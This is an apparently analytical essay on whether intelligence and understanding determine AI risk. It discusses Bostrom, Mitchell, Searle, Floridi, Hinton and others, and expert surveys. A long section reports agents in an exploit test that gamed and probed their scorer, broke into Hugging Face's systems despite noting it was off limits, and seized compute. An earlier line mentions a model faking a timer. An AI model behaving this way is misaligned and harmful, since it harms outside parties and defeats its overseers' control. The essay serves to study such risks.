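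Müller and Cannon could say that such a mind isn't superintelligent, because a superintelligence has to excel at ethics too. But that would only settle how to use the word, and Bostrom is interested in what different systems would do. A machine that outdid us at engineering, computer hacking, strategy and persuasion but was hopeless at ethics would be as hard to control as a superintelligence in Bostrom's full sense. So the standard argument requires only a machine with enough of the abilities that would make it dangerous. The dispute should be about whether a machine can have those abilities without a concern for what is right.

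Persuasion is probably the hardest of them to separate from moral understanding, since a machine needs to know a lot about people's moral feelings to manipulate those people. But a confidence trickster knows which promises his victim will trust and why breaking them is wrong, and he breaks them anyway. Müller and Cannon consider the possibility that an AI might see what is right and not be moved by it. They object that an AI without motivation might not be dangerous. That is true, but it doesn't apply to the trickster, who lacks the motive to do what is right but has plenty of others.

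Häggström lists three claims that would all have to be true for intelligence to make a machine good: an objectively true morality exists, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover it, and knowing it compels the agent to obey it. He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Someone who gave the first claim a probability of 60%, and each later claim 60% given the ones before it, would give all three together a probability of $0.6^3$, or about 22%.

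People would be safe only if the true morality also protected them. Bostrom has discussed the possibility that only pleasure matters. A perfectly moral machine might then turn all the matter it could reach into whatever arrangement produces the most pleasure per kilogram, which is unlikely to be human brains. Müller and Cannon say that there would be little point in calling human extinction a risk if it were the best outcome, but many people would still want to know about it in advance.

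They also suspect that the standard argument relies on relativism, the view that any goal is as good as any other. If it does, its defenders can call extinction bad only by their own standards. Häggström doubts that there is an objective morality, but says he argues about ethics almost daily. The orthogonality thesis doesn't require his doubts, since someone who believes firmly in objective right and wrong can also believe that a wicked genius is possible.

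### Knowing what people want and caring about it

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a superintelligent climate-control system that is told to restore carbon dioxide to pre-industrial levels and decides to reduce the human population to zero. In *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'* (2019), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objects that this machine is supposed to surpass people in general wisdom and yet lacks their common sense. She thinks that emotions, desires, values and social judgement are parts of general intelligence that can't easily be separated from it. In her view, an intelligent machine's goals would develop along with the rest of its mind as it lived in human society, and nobody could simply insert them. She adds that she can't prove this.

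Russell and Mitchell debated each other on the Munk Debates podcast in 2021. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021), Russell argued for the motion that the quest for "true AI" is one of the great existential risks of our time. The Computing Community Consortium, an American computing body on whose council Mitchell sat, reports that he compared an AI that has a fixed objective to King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and lost his food and family. His modern example was a system that maximises clicks on a web page and ignores everything else. Mitchell replied that superintelligence was far off, and that the risks that deserved attention were surveillance and biased or untrustworthy systems.

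Much of the debate was about the word "intelligent". *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, an essay by a listener, recounts Mitchell's view that a truly intelligent machine would understand what we mean by an incomplete instruction, and that it would be a mistake to call a machine superhuman if it burned up all the energy in the universe to carry out a simple task. The essay concludes that Russell used the word to mean the power to steer the future towards a goal, while Mitchell meant something closer to being helpful, so they did not really disagree about the machines.

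Mitchell claims that no machine could have the general abilities Russell fears without the common sense and values that would restrain it. This is a claim about what can exist, so Russell can't answer it just by letting her keep the word "intelligent" for helpful machines and worrying about the others. According to *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a workshop report, one fallacy Mitchell sees in AI is the idea that intelligence can exist in a "pure" form, apart from the goals and limits of a particular kind of agent. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) traces this idea partly to the picture of the mind as an information processor that could do without a body.

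Later events support half of Mitchell's case. Current chatbots usually grasp what an ordinary instruction leaves unsaid. When asked how to restore carbon dioxide to its old level, they talk about power stations and forests, and they can explain why killing everyone isn't what the questioner meant. A misunderstanding like the climate machine's now looks less likely than it did in 2019. But these systems acquired much of this common sense from text, whereas Mitchell expected machines to acquire it by living in human society. She also thought generally intelligent machines were many decades away, if not centuries, which is harder to maintain after the results of 2026.

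The other half of her case is that a machine which knows what we mean will also act on it. In reply to the listener's essay, a reader argues that a machine may be able to tell what people mean by an instruction without checking whether its own basic goals match what its makers intended. People can discover that they want something different from what their parents hoped, and keep wanting it. A tax adviser may know exactly what a law was meant to achieve and use that knowledge to find a way round it. The model that rewrote a timer to make a slow program look fast may be a small example, if it knew that its developers wanted a faster program.

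In an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Russell proposes building machines that are uncertain about the true objective, which he expects to make them more deferential. Suppose a household robot estimates that a plan has a 90% chance of gaining the family 10 points and a 10% chance of losing them 20. Going ahead is worth $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 20 = 7$ points on average. If the robot asks first, the interruption loses the family 1 point, but they can veto a bad plan, so asking is worth $0.9 \times 10 - 1 = 8$. A robot that was certain the plan was good would never ask. The uncertain robot has a reason to ask only because it is trying to maximise the family's points. Uncertainty about what people want gives a paperclip maximiser no reason to consult them, unless it needs their help to make paperclips. Russell's proposal therefore works well for a machine that cares about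 what people want but misunderstands it, though someone must still give the machine that concern.

### Possible minds and likely minds

People on both sides often read the orthogonality thesis as a stronger claim than it is. Bostrom says in a footnote that nearly any combination of goal and intelligence is logically possible, and that this doesn't make it easy to give a superintelligence a particular goal. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends an even narrower version. He says the thesis is false if taken literally, because an agent that wants above all to be stupid won't stay intelligent for long, and no agent could function if it took twenty years to check what its goal was. He sets such cases aside and argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with almost any goal. Anyone who denies this would have to say that, for some goal, even a society that spent a million years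 trying couldn't build a machine that pursued it effectively.

This weak reading is hard to reject unless something like Kant's view is true. It is also enough to refute the claim that a clever machine must be kind. Armstrong points out that great scientists have ranged from humanitarians to Philipp Lenard, a Nobel laureate who became a committed Nazi.

The weak reading doesn't support a stronger one, on which we can learn nothing about a machine's goals from its intelligence and should expect them to be like a random draw from all possible goals. On the stronger reading, disaster would be almost certain, because very few possible goals leave room for human beings. But although any soup could contain arsenic, so that we can't assume a soup is safe to eat, it doesn't follow that most soups are poisonous. Developers don't choose goals at random. Most want machines that people can live with,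 and they train language models on human writing and judgements. Armstrong himself says the thesis is mainly a warning to designers that they must work on goals as well as intelligence.

How likely a machine is to have a dangerous goal therefore depends on how it gets its goals. In 2012 Bostrom thought it would probably be easier to build a superintelligence whose only goal was to calculate the digits of π than one with human values. That was plausible if programmers had to write the goal themselves. Developers now have trouble giving a trained model any exact goal, simple or humane, and training can favour what raters find convincing over what is true or good. Bostrom also warned that a machine with the wrong goal might cooperate only while cooperation served that goal. If so, good behaviour under supervision is weaker evidence of good goals than it seems.

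Häggström is closer to Müller and Cannon than their dispute about validity suggests. He concludes only that the risk isn't zero, because nobody can be certain of the Moral Realism Tall Order. For reasons he gives elsewhere, he estimates the risk at roughly 10% over the next hundred years. Müller and Cannon admit that they may be wrong about the standard argument, and think purely instrumental AI could do very great damage if people designed or used it badly.

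On the orthogonality thesis, an AI that reflects on its goal could settle on almost any goal, while on the Tall Order it could settle only on the one true morality. Armstrong pointed out to Häggström that there is a possibility between these extremes. Reflection might lead to one of a moderate number of goals, some good for people and some terrible, depending on the goal the AI started with. Reflection would then matter as much as Müller and Cannon think, but developers would still have to get the starting goal right.

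## Whether a machine without understanding could be dangerous

An AI's starting goal matters only if machines can have goals, and John Searle thought they couldn't. In his 2014 review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for the *New York Review of Books*, he dismissed the idea that computers might rise up and kill us because they have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency" (quoted in Hibbard, 2014, *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*).

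### Malice, and a dishwasher

Searle was relying on his older argument that a program handles symbols without understanding them. He expected people to reply that a machine need only behave dangerously to be a threat, and he accepted that it doesn't matter whether a computer is conscious if it can fly a plane or win at chess. But people who fear a malicious superintelligence fear real malice, and he thought malice required consciousness. He still thought machines could be dangerous. The Hedgehog Review (2014) quotes him as saying he could easily imagine a conscious person programming robots to kill every human in sight.

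This is a good argument against a machine that hates us, but Bostrom's case doesn't depend on hatred. His agent that calculates digits of π removes people because they might interfere. A combine harvester can likewise kill a fawn lying in the wheat without anyone wishing it harm. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), published by MIRI, an American institute that studies the dangers of superintelligence, credits Searle with drawing out real ambiguities in how we talk about minds, but criticises him for barely engaging with Bostrom's ideas.

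Searle's claim that computers have no motivation is more relevant. If a computer wants nothing, whatever it does comes from the people who built and used it, and they are the ones to worry about. In *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L* (2015), Luciano Floridi reaches the same conclusion by another route. He describes our machines as no cleverer than a toaster, yet better than we are at more and more tasks. He sees no conflict in this, because a dishwasher also cleans plates without thinking about them. It can do so because engineers built a box in which the job can be done that way. Floridi thinks we are doing something similar to the whole world, filling it with devices and data until a program can land an aircraft or find the quickest way to the office without understanding anything. The serious risk is then that people misuse such programs.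 In his pun, the problem is "Humanity At Large" rather than HAL, the murderous computer in the film *2001*.

Floridi also thought superintelligence was too far-fetched to worry about, because nobody knew how to build it and fast growth usually levels off. To illustrate the second point, he borrowed a joke from *The Economist* that turkeys, which had grown from 13.2 pounds in 1929 to more than 30, would be as big as people in 150 years. He also offered to eat a plate of aubergine, which he hates, if a program won the gold medal in a contest based on Turing's test before July 2018. None did, but by 2025 judges in a similar test were picking GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they picked the actual people. His dismissal of superintelligence therefore holds up less well than his claim that machines can succeed without understanding, which doesn't depend on it.

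### What a machine can predict and bring about

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, answered Searle within weeks. He thought Searle had things backwards, because the danger of AI depends on what it does, not on whether it is conscious. Google had gone to great lengths to make its self-driving cars safe, although nobody thought the cars were malicious. A computer that ran the world economy would be far more dangerous, even without malice. Hibbard noted in particular that a machine might deceive itself about what it observes, or tamper with the source of approval for its actions, for instance by changing the people who judge it.

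In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI divide intelligence into predicting and steering, neither of which requires consciousness. A driver on the way to the airport predicts when the lights will change, and steers by choosing the turns that will get her there. They say that a chess program that defends its queen behaves as if it wanted to win, and that its opponent loses whether or not the program really wants anything.

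One can write steering as a rule for choosing an action $a$ that makes a goal $G$ as likely as possible:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a P(G \mid \text{the system does } a).$$

Suppose a program runs a dam, and its goal is to meet a yearly target for electricity. Releasing water on the usual schedule gives it a 90% chance of meeting the target. Holding the water back raises that to 97% but has a 20% chance of flooding the village below. The program holds the water back because its goal includes only the electricity target. It doesn't dislike the villagers, and it can make this choice without understanding what a village is.

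But the formula does require some kinds of understanding. The program has to predict what would happen *if it acted*, and it can't do that just from a record of what usually goes together, such as barometer readings and storms. A program that steers well therefore has to pass Woodward's what-if test. So a machine might be very dangerous without any understanding, if understanding means consciousness or symbols with a meaning of their own. If it means a grasp of how things depend on one another, a machine with none would be about as dangerous as a flood or a virus, which can be very dangerous but can't make a new plan when people protect themselves against it.

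Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, thinks that language models understand, and that this is part of the danger. In his view, a program can't predict the next word well without grasping what the earlier words mean. One of his examples is a puzzle about a house whose rooms are white, blue or yellow. Yellow paint fades to white within a year, and the owner wants every room white in two years. GPT-4 told him to repaint the blue rooms and leave the yellow ones alone. He also says that copies of a model can share what each has learned far faster than people can, and that a machine that has read our novels and Machiavelli will know how to manipulate us. At the end of 2024 he put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within thirty years at 10 to 20%.

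Hinton's argument has the same weakness as any inference from good answers to understanding, since a model may have been trained on many puzzles like the one about the paint. In judging the danger, though, he hardly disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares, because what he calls understanding is mostly what they call prediction.

### Too little understanding, or too much power

Brian Cantwell Smith feared that people would be so impressed by machines that are good at reckoning that they would use them where a situation calls for judgement. Suppose a court uses a program to advise on bail, and the program rates a man as a higher risk because he once missed a hearing. A clerk who asked him why would learn that he was at his mother's funeral. The program has no field for that information and does not understand why it matters. Smith also worried that people would come to think of their own minds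 as reckoning machines and expect only reckoning from each other.

Daniel Dennett likewise thought the real danger was that we would hand authority to machines long before they had earned it, not that they would seize it. In *The Hedgehog Review*, Ned O'Gorman makes this point against Searle. He accepts that computers have no beliefs or desires but is not reassured, because people already behave as though computers had them.

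For Smith and Dennett, then, a machine is dangerous when it understands less than people think. This is compatible with Hinton's view that competence can make a machine dangerous, because both dangers can exist at once.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that what matters is power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, rather than intelligence. They argue that people owe their power much more to technology than to raw intelligence. A fool in charge of a power station can do far more than a brilliant prisoner in a locked cell. Society can therefore let machines become more capable without letting them become powerful, by limiting their access, monitoring them, building in ways to stop them and having people audit their work. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that anyone would put something like a paperclip maximiser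 in charge of anything important, because a system that misread instructions so badly would fail at small jobs first and nobody would give it bigger ones.

A defender of Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that confinement only works on a system that can't find a way out. Whether a system can use its intelligence to gain power that nobody gave it is a factual question, and there was some evidence on it in the summer of 2026.

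### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. In the test, a model has to break into a program through a particular weakness and bring back a secret string of characters as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, copies of a model that each work on a problem without supervision. It intended to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, and it ran them with fewer safeguards than the models it sells.

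Some of the problems were probably impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 problems had never been solved by any of the company's models. Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat and found one another in the process. Of the problems they then discussed, 93% were among those 198.

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of them helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI's security team noticed suspicious activity on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July and traced it to the break-in the next day.

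Most of the agents were trying to find out how the program that scored their work operated, not to get Hugging Face's secrets. They had already worked out the secret strings, but they had read a published description of the test and concluded that the scorer would also check *how* they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers days earlier, and the attack did not improve their scores.

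Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July that the AI didn't know it was hacking and was just completing a task. METR later found evidence against this. The agents worked through their problems in intermediate text, where many of them wrote that Hugging Face was out of bounds. One noted that the user had authorised an attack only on the target server. Another wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR's evidence is limited because it checked this point on samples of 10 to 30 transcripts out of more than a thousand, and it had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that it calls often unreliable.

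### How the four judgements fare

Searle inferred that machines without real motives wouldn't set out to cause harm by themselves, but OpenAI describes "dangerous actions that no human directed". If the agents had no motives, then that kind of harm doesn't require them. A follower of Searle may be right that text about being out of bounds no more proves knowledge than the Chinese Room's answers do, that nobody died, and that "uprising" is far too grand a word, but none of this makes Searle's reassurance sound.

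Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, thinks it would be silly not to talk about the agents' motives. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, she says that training on human text gives models human concepts, such as sacrifice, and that further training on difficult tasks rewards them for pursuing goals inventively. Training may have rewarded some of the separate habits, but it can't have rewarded the whole plan, since the agents had never attacked Hugging Face in training. She also warns that their drives are very different from ours in many ways.

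Floridi has a better case than Searle, because OpenAI made several human mistakes. It set problems that may have had no solution and left its monitoring switched off for these tests. One of its teams had also seen early signs in late May, but the right people didn't grasp what they meant. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In a letter about Searle's review, Floridi had written that the pressing question is not whether machines can think but what our surroundings enable them to achieve. That fits what happened in July fairly well, since everything the agents needed was already online. But Floridi thought the risk lay in *misuse*, and nobody used these agents against Hugging Face. OpenAI can be to blame and the agents can still be dangerous, just as we blame a careless owner whose dog bites a child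 and also call the dog dangerous.

Hibbard's comment fits the incident best, because the agents spent most of their effort trying to deceive or tamper with the scorer, which is close to his machine that interferes with the source of its approval. Yudkowsky and Soares's account fits less well, because the agents steered very persistently based on a bad prediction. They were wrong about the scorer and, with some confidence, about when the computers they were running on would next restart. If they had understood the scorer correctly, most of them would have had no reason to access Hugging Face.

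Hinton can point to what the agents did understand. They found software weaknesses that nobody had reported, and they ran experiments. Some gave up their own chance of passing so that the others could learn how the scorer behaved, much like pushing the barometer's needle to see what happens. They also pooled their discoveries, as Hinton feared copies of a model would.

The agents almost entirely ignored people. They often thought about how to get past automatic checks, but METR found only rare and weak signs of plans to escape human notice. After they gained control of a group of OpenAI's research computers, they were so conspicuous that the company soon shut them down. Cotra doesn't find this very reassuring, because the same models work as chatbots and know a great deal about people. She thinks the agents would probably have made equally ambitious plans for dealing with humans if the published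 description had mentioned human checkers instead of an automatic scorer.

The incident suggests that understanding can make a machine safer or more dangerous, depending on what it understands. A better understanding of the scorer would have made these agents safer, but more attention to people would probably have made them harder to catch. Chen, Grimm and colleagues' advice to ask *what* a system understands therefore applies to danger as well.

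The agents' reasoning also supports Smith's view that machines lack judgement. One of them wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and carried on. It had the right reason to stop but gave more weight to a worthless one. A few other agents refused to join in and called the hacking unethical. One vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it would manipulate a person, though METR thinks the same agent likely took part in the break-in. Across all the transcripts, METR found between three and six cases in which an agent considered telling a human, and none in which an agent did.

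Smith's main fear, though, was that people would trust machines with decisions, and nobody had given these agents a decision about Hugging Face. The investigation of the attack fits that fear better. Three people couldn't read a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so they relied partly on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model whose copies had taken part in the attack. METR admits that it would have been hard to tell if the model was misleading them.

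One of OpenAI's follow-up tests gives Narayanan and Kapoor some support. When the company ran ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software of its ordinary ChatGPT product, the tendency to compromise its systems could drop more than a hundredfold. On their view, this is ordinary safety engineering, which OpenAI had neglected. But a hundredfold reduction may not be enough with so many agents. If 2% of 20,000 agents would try to break out, it would still leave 4 of the 400 attempts, and one message from one agent was enough to start the exchange that the other 1,200 joined.

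The harder problem for them is that the agents gained power they had not been given, and gained more by working together. According to METR, many worked to increase what the group could do in general, such as its access to the internet, without a clear idea of how this would help them pass. Power may be the right thing to watch, but here the agents' power depended on what they could work out.

### Whether the definition decides the verdict

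The writers above don't differ about the danger in ways that closely match what they mean by "intelligence" and "understanding". Floridi and Hibbard agree that machines can achieve a lot without understanding, but Floridi found the fear of superintelligence laughable, while Hibbard shared that fear. Hinton attributes understanding to language models, and Yudkowsky and Soares think the question of whether machines understand can be set aside, but all three fear extinction.

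Two studies of larger groups had similar results. In the first, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading AI conference, and 111 responded. He defined artificial general intelligence for all of them as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, but they still disagreed. He found two clusters of belief, which he calls "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". The table gives the share of all respondents who agreed with each statement, then the average answer in three groups, from 1 for strong disagreement to 5 for strong agreement.

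| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
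| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Safety researchers and academics differ by only about half a point on the statement about tools without goals, the one closest to Searle's view. They differ by more than one and a half points on whether we can turn the machines off. This suggests that they disagree more about whether people can control machines than about what machines are, so their disagreement is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's question than to Searle's.

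However, the safety researchers made up only 9% of the sample, and their averages are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests there were just seven of them. Most came from a single fellowship programme in AI safety. The response rate was 10%, so the other groups may not be typical either.

Field's own explanation is that respondents differ in how familiar they are with the ideas. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the term for Bostrom's idea that different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones. The least worried respondents were the least familiar with such ideas. Field hopes that explaining the concepts better would help, but the causation could run the other way, since people who worry about a danger are more likely to read about it.

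The second study found that long discussion didn't close the gap. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes the worried group as specialists recommended by a charity that funds AI safety work and by people in the same circles. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of predicting events. The two sides read, argued and forecast for eight weeks, during which the median sceptic worked 80 hours and the median worried participant 31.

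The worried group and the sceptics both defined disaster strictly, as humanity dying out or collapsing for at least a million years. At the start, the worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause this by 2100 was 25%, and the sceptics' was 0.1%. Eight weeks later the figures were 20% and 0.12%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

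Disagreement about how able machines will become does not explain the split between the two groups either. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of the mental tasks that matter to the economy. They disagreed about how soon AI would go far beyond us in everything, how often it would develop goals that could lead to our extinction, how hard it would be to kill every human being, and how well society would respond. The worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. Their estimates of the risk from AI were closer, at 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics, when they covered a thousand years and included disasters short of extinction.

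Some of the gap came from general beliefs that weren't about AI. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many steps. The worried group started from the idea that the arrival of a cleverer species, such as ours, has often been fatal to others. Twenty-two people are too few to show how common these attitudes are, and each side came from a rather narrow circle. Still, the study is good evidence that people can agree on their definitions and on what machines will be able to do, yet differ more than a hundredfold in their estimates of the danger.

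Definitions do matter for some forecasts. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. They asked some when machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines could fully automate every *occupation*. The two events sound almost the same, but the combined forecasts gave even odds for the first by 2047 and for the second only by 2116. Differences in wording can therefore make predictions about "human-level AI" hard to compare, though this concerns dates more than danger.

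The sceptics in the Institute's study were little moved by theory, but they said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would change their minds. One of the best questions that the two groups found was whether METR or a similar body would report AI with abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The agents of July 2026 did not go that far in METR's account, but they did seek power and cause real harm, which the sceptics also ranked high among the things that would change their minds. The answer to the METR question would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups on average. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate how informative a good question was with an imaginary sceptic who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1%. If an event that he thought 20% likely happens, his estimate rises to about 3.4%, still far below the worried group's 20%. If it doesn't happen, his estimate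 falls to about 0.4%.
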